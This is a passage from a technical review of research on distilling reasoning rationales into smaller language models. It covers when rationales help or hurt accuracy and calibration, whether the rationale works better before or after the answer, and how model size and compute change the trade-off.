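The direction of the effects varied less than their size. On six of the datasets, Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other students (Qwen-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and the chat version of LLaMA-2-7B) and with rationales from two stronger teachers, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini. With each of these students and teachers, rationales still lowered accuracy on some tasks. Prompts written by two other people produced the same pattern of gains and losses. Training one student on several tasks at once did not reverse the effect on any of the three tasks they checked, whether they mixed only tasks with similar effects or all the tasks.

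None of these checks used a recent student model. The paper appeared in 2025, but Zhu and colleagues note that they originally did the work in January 2024.

### Why the language tasks lost accuracy

A rationale could lower accuracy because of its content, or merely because it puts text between the question and the answer. To separate the two, Zhu and colleagues replaced each rationale with numbered placeholder tokens that carried no information, matching the average rationale length in each dataset (55 placeholders for WiC, 38 for QQP and 32 for Winogrande). On all three tasks, the student then scored about as well as it did with answer-only fine-tuning. They conclude that the format and the extra computation do no harm and that the loss comes from the meaning of the rationales.

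This rules out the simplest alternative, but two explanations remain. Faulty reasoning may mislead the student at test time, or the student may learn less about the answers during training. The placeholder test cannot distinguish between them because the placeholders are the same every time. A student soon predicts them almost perfectly, and from then on nearly all of the training signal comes from the answer. Real rationales are never that predictable, so they continue to provide most of the signal.

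An error analysis supports the first explanation. Zhu and colleagues collected 100 questions that the answer-only student got right and the student with rationales got wrong, and sorted them by what happened in the rationale.

| Problem | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning is illogical | 57% | Jeffrey stays up later than Hunter to watch TV because someone wakes up late. The student reasoned that Jeffrey stays up because the other person wakes up late, and answered Hunter. |
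| The reasoning misses the point | 18% | Sun Microsystems postpones a user conference. The student discussed the company's decisions and chose Business. The correct label is Science and Technology. |
| The reasoning only repeats the question | 23% | What position did Willie Davis play in baseball? The student restated the question and chose Entity. The correct label is Human Being. |
| The answer contradicts the reasoning | 2% | The student reasoned that the law-abiding man had the restraining order, then named Joseph. The law-abiding man was Adam. |

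The student reasoned to one answer and gave another in only two cases, whereas OPT, in the 2022 prompting experiments, often copied true sentences and then ignored them. The fine-tuned student follows its rationale closely, so a bad rationale usually leads to a wrong answer. However, the sample leaves out questions that the student got right only because of the rationale, so it shows how rationales fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

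Two of the examples also suggest that the student trained with rationales sometimes gave a reasonable answer that the dataset counts as wrong. A story about a company postponing its conference could well be business news, and few people would guess that a question about a baseball position belongs under "Human Being". A student can learn such conventions directly from thousands of labels, but a rationale based on the ordinary meaning of the words may support a different label.

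The filter for correct answers cannot prevent this, because it keeps any rationale that reaches the label. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether 360 of the training rationales were helpful. It flagged one, and a human checker overruled it. The text was a product review whose writer found one program so easy that a second, bundled program was of no use. The dataset labels the review negative, and the rationale treated "no use" as a bad experience. GPT-4o's stated reason for flagging it was that the writer might not have needed the second program. That objection seems fair, and the rationale seems written to justify a label that the text barely supports.

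Zhu and colleagues also tested whether a rationale leads to its answer gradually. They cut one rationale off after each token and had the model generate 100 answers from each fragment. The probability of the final answer rose and fell until a single sharp change near one phrase settled the answer, rather than increasing steadily as they had expected. Much of that rationale evidently did not narrow down the answer, although one example cannot show how common this is.

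### Estimating the effect from a task's difficulty

Zhu and colleagues suspected that rationales help more on harder tasks. They measured a task's difficulty in three ways, using the average length of GPT-3.5's rationales, the average length of LLaMA-2's rationales, and the accuracy of the answer-only student. They prompted LLaMA-2 with worked examples from three other tasks so that its rationales would not imitate the style of the task being measured.

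For LLaMA-2's rationales, with average length $L$, the fitted line is

$$\Delta\text{Acc} = 0.0029\,L - 0.5567,$$

where $\Delta\text{Acc}$ is the accuracy with rationales minus the accuracy with answers only, as a fraction. The two methods break even where the right-hand side is zero, at $L = 0.5567/0.0029 \approx 192$. Every ten units of length add 2.9 points. A task with an average length of 150 should lose about 12 points, and one with an average of 250 should gain about 17.

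Zhu and colleagues never state the unit of rationale length, but their appendices suggest it is very probably characters. They list average lengths of 231 for WiC and 233 for Winogrande, but when they matched placeholder tokens to the average rationale for the same tasks, they needed only 55 and 32. Those counts roughly fit rationales of about 230 characters, not 230 tokens. If so, the break-even point is about 192 characters, or one or two sentences, and reading it as 192 tokens would set the threshold several times too high.

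The line also works only with the lengths of LLaMA-2's rationales. The 233 for Winogrande appears to be the length of GPT-3.5's rationales, and putting it into the formula gives a predicted gain of 12 points on a task where accuracy fell. Across the 18 tasks, the correlation between rationale length and the change in accuracy was 0.001 for GPT-3.5's rationales and 0.71 for LLaMA-2's, so the length of LLaMA-2's rationales accounts for about half of the variation between tasks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's lengths are distorted by its fine-tuning, which may have included questions like those in GSM8K.

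A second formula uses the accuracy of the answer-only student, $\text{Acc}_{\text{FT}}$. Both versions of the paper print it as

$$\Delta\text{Acc} = 0.8031\,\text{Acc}_{\text{FT}} + 0.6730.$$

This cannot be right. It gives a gain of at least 67 points on every task, and a gain of more than 100 points wherever the answer-only student scores above 41%. In the matching plot, the accuracy axis runs backwards, from high to low, and the gains rise along it. The surrounding text likewise treats low accuracy as a sign of a hard task that benefits more. The first term should almost certainly be negative:

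$$\Delta\text{Acc} = 0.6730 - 0.8031\,\text{Acc}_{\text{FT}}.$$

With this correction, training with rationales and training on answers alone produce the same score when the answer-only student scores about 84%. If that student scores 95%, rationales should lower the score by about 9 points. If it scores 20%, they should raise the score by about 51 points, which is the gain on GSM8K.

The fit looks impressive, with a correlation of 0.93 in strength, but part of it is arithmetic. $\Delta\text{Acc}$ is itself the difference between two scores, and one of those scores is $\text{Acc}_{\text{FT}}$. Adding $\text{Acc}_{\text{FT}}$ to both sides gives the accuracy with rationales:

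$$\text{Acc}_{\text{rationale}} = 0.6730 + 0.1969\,\text{Acc}_{\text{FT}}.$$

This line is nearly flat. The student trained with rationales scores between about 70% and 87% whether the answer-only student scores 15% or 100%. The gain from rationales is therefore large where answer-only training fails and negative where it succeeds, and this would be true even if rationales had no special connection with difficulty. Prompting shows the same pattern, since a model that already answers well directly loses accuracy unless nearly all of its rationales are sound.

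Both lines are rough guides at best. Four of the 18 datasets are similar sets of arithmetic problems with gains above 40 points, and such outliers can strongly affect a fitted line. Zhu and colleagues checked the lines on only two further datasets, one on whether film reviews are subjective and one on tracking coin flips. When they prompted GPT-3.5 instead of training a student, the correlations dropped to 0.56 for LLaMA-2's lengths and 0.60 for accuracy.

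The length formula also fails for longer rationales. It predicts a gain of 100 points at 537 characters, and many current reasoning traces run to thousands of tokens. Its coefficients describe LLaMA-2-7B trained on short explanations from GPT-3.5. The more general lesson, that rationales add little where answer-only training already works, is better supported than the formula's numbers.

### Confidence

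Training changes a model's calibration as well as its accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Zhu and colleagues measured confidence as the share of sampled outputs that gave the winning answer in the vote, so seven out of ten meant a confidence of 0.7.

They measured calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). This sorts $N$ predictions into ten bins by confidence, compares the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions $n_m$ it holds:

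$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|$$

In an invented example, a model makes 60 predictions with full confidence and gets 45 right, a gap of 0.25. It makes another 40 with confidence 0.6 and gets 24 right, which leaves no gap. Its ECE, for which lower is better, is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.15.

Training with rationales improved calibration on 12 of the 18 tasks. On the five tasks with the largest improvements, mostly mathematics, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.506 for the student trained only on answers and 0.059 for the student trained with rationales. Before fine-tuning, the model's average ECE was 0.122 when it answered directly and 0.105 when it reasoned. Answer-only fine-tuning had thus made the student badly overconfident on these tasks, while training with rationales had not.

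Zhu and colleagues explain that a student can keep lowering its loss on an answer it already gets right by becoming more confident in it. With a long rationale, the student has many other words to predict, so raising its confidence in one final word or number contributes less to lowering the loss.

The two effects move together. With $\Delta\text{ECE}$ defined so that a positive value is an improvement, the fitted line is

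$$\Delta\text{ECE} = 0.7479\,\Delta\text{Acc} + 0.0456,$$

with a correlation of 0.97. On this line, accuracy can fall by about 6 points before calibration gets worse, which would explain why calibration improved on more tasks than accuracy did. On QQP, where accuracy fell by 9.2 points, calibration worsened slightly.

Zhu and colleagues think the link exists because difficulty drives both effects. The link probably also has a simpler cause in how ECE is calculated. If an answer-only student gives the same answer in all ten samples for every question, its confidence is always 1 and its ECE equals its error rate. The more such a student gets wrong, the more rationales can improve both its error rate and its ECE.

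### Relying on the wrong clues

A model can also predict the right label by relying on spurious correlations. In SNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled for entailment, pairs containing the word "sleeping" are more likely than average to be contradictions, and pairs that share most of their words are more likely to be entailments. A model that learns these correlations can score well but fail on pairs where they do not hold. Because a rationale explains why the label is correct, it might make a student less likely to rely on them.

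Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested this by training more than 700 models on explanations written by people. They used two sizes each of T5, BART and GPT-2, from 140 to 774 million parameters. The explanation followed the label, so it could affect the answer only through training. They scored each model on the normal test questions, on expert-written challenge sets, and on "hard" test questions, where following the spurious clues gives the wrong label.

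On entailment, explanations made BART and GPT-2 more robust when training data was scarce. With more data, up to 100,000 examples, explanations lowered several robustness scores for every model except the larger BART. They lowered T5's score on HANS, one of the challenge sets, at every amount of data. Within each family, the larger model generally gained more or lost less from explanations.

A plausible reading is that explanations supply information that a student with few examples lacks, while a student with many examples can learn the task without them. The second task, CommonSenseQA, supports this reading less strongly. Results there, where Ross and colleagues had at most 7,598 training questions, varied between models, and most gains on the hard questions were no larger than the uncertainty in the averages. They point out that SNLI contains far more spurious clues than CommonSenseQA,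 which may leave more for explanations to correct.

Ross and colleagues also compared kinds of explanation on CommonSenseQA, using the larger BART and 1,000 training questions. Test accuracy without explanations was 48.3%. Explanations of why the correct option is right raised it by 2.2 points. Explanations of why the other options are wrong lowered it by 4.1 points, and paragraphs that combined the two lowered it by 2.3. The harmful kinds were about twice as long as the helpful kind, but cutting them to the helpful kind's maximum length made the losses slightly larger. The gain is less than twice its standard error of 1.3 points, while the largest loss is more than three times its own. Ross and colleagues suggest that text mainly about wrong answers is less relevant to the label the student must learn.

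People wrote all of these explanations, so a rationale is not safe to train on just because a person wrote it. *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) found a similar problem in an older kind of rationale, the parts of a text that a person marks as evidence for an answer. On MultiRC, a reading test, the language model BERT scored 68% when it saw the whole passage and 74% when it saw only the marked sentences. The marked sentences usually helped by removing distractions.

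However, the model answered 26% of the examples wrongly when it saw only the marked text, and it would have answered 27% of these correctly from the full passage. Seeing only the marked text therefore changed a right answer to a wrong one in about 7% of all examples. One human rationale for a claim about a film company left out the sentence that named the company's actual owner. Leaving out evidence did more harm than including irrelevant text.

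Carton and colleagues then trained a model to pick out the human-marked text and answer from it. Accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.0% on MultiRC and from 89.7% to 87.8% on an entailment task, and rose from 90.2% to 90.7% on a fact-checking task. The human markings explain little of the MultiRC loss, because the same kind of model scored 67.2% when it chose its evidence without them. On the entailment task, the markings lowered accuracy by about a point, in addition to the loss from the model's design.

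When Carton and colleagues excluded from training every rationale that led the model to a wrong answer, accuracy barely changed on MultiRC and fell by about a point on the other two tasks. They suspect that losing this training data hurt the model. Other changes helped on MultiRC and fact-checking, including showing the model the full text with the evidence tagged instead of hiding everything else. Their best MultiRC model reached 71.2% accuracy.

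### Newer models

In later experiments on sentiment analysis, Huang and Wang's *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) found that reasoning can still hurt performance on simple language tasks. Performance was measured by F1, a score that combines how many cases of a class a model finds with how many of its labels are correct. Reasoning lowered F1 by up to 19.9 points when models chose between positive and negative, but raised it by up to 16.0 points when they chose among 27 emotions. Models distilled to reason scored 3 to 18 points below their base models on the simpler tasks, though a few examples in the prompt recovered part of the loss. These models were distilled for general reasoning, not on sentiment rationales, so the result is more relevant to the side effects of distillation than to Zhu and colleagues' question.

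In two studies of prompting, reasoning often did not improve classification. *Reasoning or Overthinking* (2025) found that direct answers matched human labels for financial sentiment better than chain-of-thought answers did, and that longer chains did worse. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) tested seven reasoning strategies with ten models on five datasets. It found no universal benefit and found that the effect depends on how subjective the task is. This is consistent with the suspicion that some rationales fail because they conflict with the annotators' conventions.

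The closest recent training result is the MuSiQue experiment by Li, Shi and colleagues, in which a 2025 student model also did better with answer-only fine-tuning, at least on the benchmark it was trained on.

Other recent work reports consistent gains. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B to rate how natural, complete and relevant conversations were. Adding explanations to the training data lowered the test loss in all 18 combinations of dataset and quality. The models trained on ratings alone often began to overfit after one pass through the data, while those trained with explanations did not. Random words from the explanations also helped, though less than the explanations themselves, and random dictionary words helped little.

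The results conflict less with the placeholder test than they first appear to. Zhu and colleagues' student had fallen below the level of answer-only training, and placeholders brought it back to that level. Here, the answer-only model had the problem. The training targets also differ. Shah and colleagues trained on ratings that three language models had produced along with the explanations, so the explanations described how the ratings came about. Humans assigned the sentiment and topic labels, and GPT-3.5 wrote about them later, so its rationales don't describe how those labels came about.

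Rationales can help on the kind of task where Zhu and colleagues saw losses, as long as the student doesn't have to write them before answering. In *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave a model two outputs, one that predicts the label and one that learns to write the teacher's rationale. They used only the first at test time. On seven tasks from SuperGLUE, the collection that also contains WiC and CommitmentBank, the model's accuracy was 0.65% to 5.47% higher in relative terms than that of a model trained without rationales. The largest gains were on entailment and cause-and-effect tasks.

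Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, obtained a similar result by putting a one-sentence reason after the answer. They trained a 400-million-parameter student on about 29,000 examples to label prompts as safe or unsafe, and measured its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe prompts. With LoRA, adding the reason raised balanced accuracy from 78.7% to 82.7%, while adding a contentless sentence of the same length did not improve it. When they updated all the parameters, the gain from the reason was only 1.3 points and could have been due to chance.

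The reasons had a larger effect on prompts unlike the training data. On harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, the LoRA student wrongly flagged 66.0% when trained without reasons and 29.1% when trained with them. For the fully updated student, the rate fell from 45.7% to 34.2%. In Ross and colleagues' entailment experiments, by contrast, explanations tended to reduce robustness once training data was plentiful.

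Part of the LoRA gain may come from a weak baseline. Alderete and colleagues tuned the learning rate only for a companion model of the same size that cannot write rationales. Its LoRA version gained 1.9 points from a lower rate, so the student that writes answers may also have scored higher with tuning.

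## Putting the rationale before or after the answer

Neither the dual-output model nor Alderete and colleagues' safety classifier had to write a rationale before answering. Order matters because each token can depend only on the tokens before it, so a mistake in a rationale that comes first can lead to a wrong answer. A rationale that comes after the answer can affect accuracy only during training, by changing the parameters that produce the answer.

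### Three training targets

For a question $x$ with answer $y$ and rationale $r$, there are three common losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale first}} = -\log P(r \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x, r)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer first}} = -\log P(y \mid x) - \log P(r \mid x, y)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{separate tasks}} = -\log P(y \mid x, t_y) - \lambda \log P(r \mid x, t_r)$$

Rationale-augmented fine-tuning usually uses the rationale-first loss. The answer-first loss factors the same joint probability, $P(r, y \mid x)$, in the opposite order, so it is the answer-only loss plus a term for the rationale.

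In the separate-task loss, $t_y$ and $t_r$ are short tags that determine whether the student writes the answer or the rationale, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the rationale task. The two outputs never appear in the same sequence, so neither can influence the other at test time.

Students trained with the answer-first or separate-task loss can stop as soon as they have answered. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found in *Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking* that this made an answer-first student at least 50 times faster than a rationale-first one.

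### Early comparisons

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) compared the two orders before chain-of-thought prompting existed. It added human-written explanations to the sentence pairs in SNLI and tested both orders with LSTMs, an older kind of neural network. Accuracy was 84.01% without explanations, 83.96% when the model predicted the label and then explained it, and 81.59% and 81.71% for two models that explained first. The label-first model was trained with a weight of 0.6 on the label loss and 0.4 on the explanation loss.

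The models differ in more than order, because the classifier that chose the label in the explain-first models received only the explanation, not the original sentences. "A woman is a person" can support either entailment or contradiction, depending on the sentences it refers to. The same kind of classifier reached 96.83% accuracy when given human explanations, so most of the errors probably came from poor generated explanations, without the original sentences to check them against.

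Explaining first did produce better explanations. In a hand check of 100 test examples, the better explain-first model wrote correct explanations about 64% of the time. The label-first model did so about 35% of the time, counting only the examples it had labelled correctly. *SCOTT* (2023) also argues for putting the rationale first, because a rationale that follows the answer or belongs to a separate task has no effect on the decision and so may not reflect how the student decided.

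Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, introduced the separate-task method for distillation. They prompted PaLM 540B for rationales and trained T5 students on them. With 220 million parameters and all the training data, accuracy in percent was:

| Training target | e-SNLI | AdversarialNLI | CommonSenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 88.4 | 43.6 | 62.2 | 62.6 |
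| Rationale, then answer | 88.9 | 43.5 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Separate tasks | 89.5 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 65.5 |

Putting the rationale first changed accuracy by less than a point in either direction, while separating the tasks helped on all four datasets. This agrees with the dual-output model's result, but the table leaves out training on a single answer-first sequence, so it does not show whether separate tasks are better. Chen and colleagues later compared those two methods on four tasks with two student models, and answer-first training did better in six of the eight comparisons, mostly by small margins.

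### What a student learns from text after the answer

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, placed the same rationales either before or after the answer. Their teacher was Mistral-7B-Instruct, and their students were GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, which have at most about two billion parameters each. The datasets were CommonSenseQA, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and QuaRel (two-option questions comparing physical quantities). They then damaged the rationales in various ways to see which parts helped. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three students.

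| Training target | CommonSenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 66.5 | 58.4 | 69.8 |
| Rationale, then answer | 69.5 | 66.4 | 73.7 |
| Answer, then rationale | 72.0 | 70.6 | 76.9 |
| Shuffled rationale, then answer | 26.6 | 38.5 | 32.9 |
| Answer, then shuffled rationale | 71.0 | 69.0 | 76.0 |
| Answer, then 15 key tokens | 73.3 | 71.5 | 77.7 |
| Answer, then 15 words similar to the answer | 67.0 | 58.4 | 69.2 |

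Moving the rationale after the answer improved every student's score on every dataset, by 3.3 points on average. This probably understates the effect of order. The teacher was given the correct answer, and its rationales followed a template that begins "The answer is B because", so even the rationale-first students produced the answer before the explanation. That would also explain why these students beat answer-only training on CommonSenseQA, where Ho and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues found losses. The gap on that dataset was much wider for Chen and colleagues' GPT-2 student, which scored 52.7% with answers only, 35.0% with the rationale first and 56.4% with the answer first.

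Shuffling the words of each rationale preserved about 86% of the average gain when the rationale came after the answer, but accuracy collapsed when it came before. With the rationale first, the QuaRel average fell well below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the students often failed to produce a valid answer. Wadhwa and colleagues saw this failure directly when they masked many of the words instead of shuffling them. Rationale-first students then wrote strings of mask symbols, often until they reached the output limit.

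To find the key tokens, Wadhwa and colleagues estimated how strongly each token in a rationale influenced the answer of a GPT-2 model that writes the rationale first. Keeping only the 15 most influential tokens worked at least as well as keeping the full rationale in seven of nine comparisons. But 15 tokens are about two-fifths of the average rationale, and in the published example they include the answer itself. Masking tokens at random also preserved some of the gain until more than about 60% were masked, so careful selection may matter less than the result suggests.

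The words still have to be relevant. Fifteen words with meanings close to the answer gave no overall benefit. Words that people picked from the QuaRel rationales as necessary for the answer gave about half the gain of the full rationales. Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that the useful tokens connect the question to the answer. When the question is whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can pitch a baseball faster, for example, these tokens include "strength" and "throw".

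*What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) suggests something similar about rationales that a model reads as input. Much of the useful signal was in short runs of neighbouring words, and Wikipedia text on the same topic did not reproduce the benefit.

On these tasks, rationales seem to help mainly as richer training data. An answer-only example gives the student one letter or word to learn from, while a rationale also shows which features of the question go with that answer. The student does not need to carry out the reasoning when it is tested.

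Another experiment by Alderete and colleagues complicates this account. Their LoRA student had scored 78.7% without reasons and 82.7% with them. When they retrained it on reasons taken from other prompts, it scored 81.1% if each reason came from a prompt with the same label and 80.3% if it could come from any prompt. Some of the gain therefore remained even when the reason was unrelated to the prompt.

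These partial gains may not be real, though. When Alderete and colleagues halved the learning rate, the label-only student improved by 1.7 points to about 80.4%, roughly matching the student trained with borrowed reasons. They did not try the lower rate on the students trained with reasons, so it is unknown how much any of the reasons would add to a well-tuned student.

Chen and colleagues propose a different mechanism. They argue that a student that gets the answer wrong will then justify it, which moves its rationale further from the teacher's and raises the loss, so training would concentrate on hard examples. They did find that the loss gap between correctly and incorrectly answered examples widened under answer-first training and stayed small under rationale-first training.

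However, their own loss conditions the rationale on the correct answer, even when the student would have answered incorrectly, so the student has no wrong answer to justify during training. The wider gap may instead mean that the rationales for hard questions are harder to predict.

### Newer students

Few studies have tested the order of rationale and answer on recent student models, and most of those concern classification or short questions. Su, Li and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to predict from health records whether a person would be diagnosed with dementia within five years. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who is later diagnosed than to a randomly chosen person who is not.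 Random guessing gives a ROC-AUC of 0.5.

Across 504 combinations of settings, the average score was 0.734 with labels only, and 0.604 and 0.592 with two styles of rationale placed before the label. In a separate test of order, Qwen3-8B scored 0.771 with labels only, 0.676 with the rationale before the label and 0.788 with the same rationale after it. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.782, 0.738 and 0.814 in the same three conditions.

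Bad rationales do not seem to be the cause. A clinical expert rated a sample of them highly, and ROC-AUC rose from about 0.56 to 0.65 when Su and colleagues added worked examples in the same style to a prompt. However, the model that wrote the training rationales was given the outcome, while the student has to write its own without it. The best rationale-first student raised 86 false alarms on 853 people, compared with 26 for the best label-only student. The rationale-first student often treated common risk factors, such as smoking and a high body mass index, as sufficient evidence. The order test covers only one disease, and the task is especially unfavourable to reasoning first because nobody can work out a future diagnosis step by step from a medical record.

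Results for models that accept images are similar but less consistent. Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B with a loss that includes both orders, then tested each order. When the models judged whether an image supports a sentence, F1 was 1 to 5 points higher with the answer first, for both models and all three labels. On questions that require outside knowledge, the differences were small and did not consistently favor either order.

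Fine-tuning changed the effect of order. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL's F1 on contradictions was 79.2% with the rationale first and 52.1% with the answer first. So results from prompting don't reliably predict which order will work better after training.

*Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026) reports that a two-billion-parameter video model got worse when its training rationales came before the answer and improved strongly when they came after. By contrast, *Post-Reasoning* (Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2026) cites two 2025 studies of vision tasks in which training with the answer before the rationale did worse than training without reasoning.

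Training on rationales can also match or beat label-only training on a classification task. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), training on both rationales and labels gave the highest balanced accuracy for three of four models and was competitive for the fourth. Students trained only on labels lost 5.5 to 9.4 points when prompted to write a rationale first, so at least part of the harm from reasoning first can come from a lack of training on rationales.

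### When the steps produce the answer

The advantage of answering first is unlikely to carry over to problems that require written calculation, because the model writes the intermediate results too late to use them in its answer. Training can improve what a model can compute before its first answer token, but it does not give the model more tokens to compute with before that point.

Chen and colleagues got apparently contrary results with students that could barely do arithmetic in either order. Answer-first training beat rationale-first training in 18 of their 24 comparisons, including nine of the 12 on arithmetic. The students, GPT2-Large and T5-Large, have fewer than a billion parameters each and scored between 5.9% and 7.0% on GSM8K. They lost little by skipping the steps because they could not carry them out. Zhu and colleagues' LLaMA-2-7B was able to do so, and it gained a great deal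 on mathematics from rationales placed first.

Sin and colleagues found that justifying an answer after stating it helps little with such problems, even in recent models. They told 13 models to state the answer immediately and then justify it, and compared this with direct answering on nine benchmarks. Accuracy rose in about 85% of the 117 model-benchmark pairs, but the gains on mathematics were mostly small and often started from very low scores. For example, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 4.4% to 10.7% on AMC 12, a school mathematics competition.

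On GSM8K, the same model scored 11.5% when it answered directly and 13.7% when it justified its answer afterwards. After Sin and colleagues trained it on its own justifications for about 3,500 other mathematics problems, it scored 13.1%. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's experiments, Llama 3.1 8B scored 85% on GSM8K when it wrote the steps first. The two teams used different prompts, but that can hardly explain a gap of more than 70 points. The larger Qwen3.5-27B also stayed below 48% on GSM8K when it gave the answer first, with or without the extra training.

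Since neither order suits every question, Chen and colleagues trained a student to choose between them. They first trained one student in each order and labelled every training question with the order that gave the lower loss. A small added module then learned to steer a new student towards one order or the other. This student matched or beat both fixed orders on all 12 tasks, with both GPT-2 and T5, but its best score on GSM8K was only 7.7%.

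## Which tasks and model sizes gain from reasoning traces

A student has to carry out the steps it learns to write, so a trace's value should depend on the student's size as well as on the task. Most of the experiments described so far used students of one or two sizes and rationales of a few sentences. In *When Does Reasoning Matter?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) trained students of five sizes on long traces from a modern reasoning model. The revised version, *Scale or Reason?* (2026), focuses on whether the traces are worth the compute they require.

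### One teacher with its reasoning on and off

The teacher was Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open-weight model whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off. It answered every training question once in each mode. Boizard and colleagues then trained one copy of each student on the answers with reasoning traces and another on the plain answers. The students were Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

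Both copies of a student start from the same parameters and train on the same questions, answered by the same teacher. The choice of questions therefore cannot explain a difference between the copies, although it could in Ho and colleagues' experiment.

The teacher is probably more accurate when it reasons, so the final answers in the two datasets will not always agree. The plain replies also contain more than a final answer. For example, when asked how many integer solutions $xyz = 2003$ has, the teacher wrote 2,806 characters with reasoning off and 26,747 with reasoning on, and reached 12 both times. In mathematics, then, the experiment mostly compares short CoT with long CoT, while Zhu and colleagues compared rationales with no rationale.

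The general training set had 1.3 million questions on knowledge, common sense, coding and mathematics, and a second set had 300,000 questions on mathematics only. The original 12 benchmarks fell into four groups by subject (general or mathematical) and format (multiple choice or open-ended). The general open-ended group contained two reading tests and IFEval, which checks whether a reply obeys instructions such as a word limit. The revised version has 18 benchmarks, with law, code and physics added. Another large model graded the answers, with a median error of about 1.2 points.

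### Accuracy at equal size

Students trained on reasoning traces did better than students of the same size trained without them in 28 of 40 comparisons, which covered five model sizes, four groups of tasks and two training sets. They did better in 18 of the 20 comparisons that used general training questions and in 10 of the 20 that used only mathematics questions.

| Training questions | Test group | Sizes that did better with traces | Selected differences, in points |
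|---|---|---|---|
| General | General multiple choice | 3B, 7B, 14B | 0.5B: −6.1 |
| General | General open-ended | All five | 0.5B: +16.4 |
| General | Mathematics, both formats | All five | |
| Mathematics only | General multiple choice | 7B, 14B | |
| Mathematics only | General open-ended | None | 0.5B: −23.6; 14B: −1.6 |
| Mathematics only | Mathematics, both formats | 1.5B and larger | |

The gains in mathematics fit the earlier evidence. The gains on general open-ended tasks are more surprising, because Sprague and colleagues had found that reasoning helped little on reading comprehension. With general training, traces raised the 0.5B student's score on general open-ended tasks but lowered it on general multiple-choice tasks. Boizard and colleagues conclude that a task's format matters as well as its subject.

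One possible reason is that a student can often recognise or guess the right option in a list but has to construct an open-ended answer. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of format, because it uses different benchmarks for each one. The general multiple-choice group includes Winogrande's puzzles about what a blank refers to, while the open-ended group has students find answers in a passage. Asking the students the same questions in both formats would test this explanation more directly.

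Changing the training questions can also turn a gain into a loss. On general open-ended tasks, the 0.5B student gained 16.4 points from traces on general questions and lost 23.6 from traces on mathematics. A student trained only on mathematics traces has no examples of reasoning about a passage or an instruction, and a small student may be unable to generalize that far. The 14B student lost only 1.6 points from mathematics traces, little more than the typical grading error. The 2025 text describes it as gaining on these tasks, so the result at that size is best treated as a tie.

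Larger students gained more from the mathematical traces. From about 3B parameters upwards, students trained on them did as well in mathematics as students trained on the general traces, with less than a quarter as many examples. They needed 7B parameters to match the students trained on general traces on general multiple-choice tasks, and 14B on general open-ended tasks. Boizard and colleagues suggest that the smallest students struggle to use traces on tasks that need little reasoning, and cite other evidence that small models have trouble learning from strong reasoners.

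### Accuracy for equal compute

A student that writes traces takes more compute to train and run than one of the same size that does not, because the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. The compute used for long traces could instead go to a larger student trained on plain replies.

In the 2025 results, 3B students trained on traces matched or came close to 14B students trained on plain replies in every group except general multiple choice. That sounds like a large saving. On open-ended tasks, however, switching a student from plain replies to traces raised the cost of running it about sevenfold. Relative to the 14B student, the 3B student's cost per answer is therefore roughly

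$$\frac{3 \times 7}{14 \times 1} = 1.5.$$

The smaller student takes about 50% more compute to reach similar accuracy. It would take less compute than the larger one only if its traces increased its compute by a factor of less than $14/3$, or about 4.7. But it needs less memory, which an operation count doesn't include.

Reasoning traces compare at least as poorly on training compute. Boizard and colleagues report that the traces are 5 to 20 times as long as plain replies. If we ignore the length of the questions, training the 3B student on traces therefore takes 1.1 to 4.3 times as much compute as training the 14B student on plain replies.

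Boizard and colleagues compared students trained on plain replies with students trained on reasoning traces by finding the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on accuracy without using more compute. Plain-reply students were on or near the frontier in most cases. Trace-trained students reached it only on open-ended tasks and at 7B parameters or more. In the 2025 version of the paper, students trained entirely on traces never reached the frontier for training compute.

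This is consistent with the results at equal size. A 7B student can do better on multiple choice with traces than without them, while a larger student trained on plain replies does at least as well with less compute. Traces are especially poorly suited to general multiple choice, because the gains are small and inconsistent and running the student takes 10 to 15 times as much compute.

The balance might shift for students above 14B, since the accuracy of plain-reply students levelled off earlier. To look ahead, Boizard and colleagues fitted each kind of student with the curve

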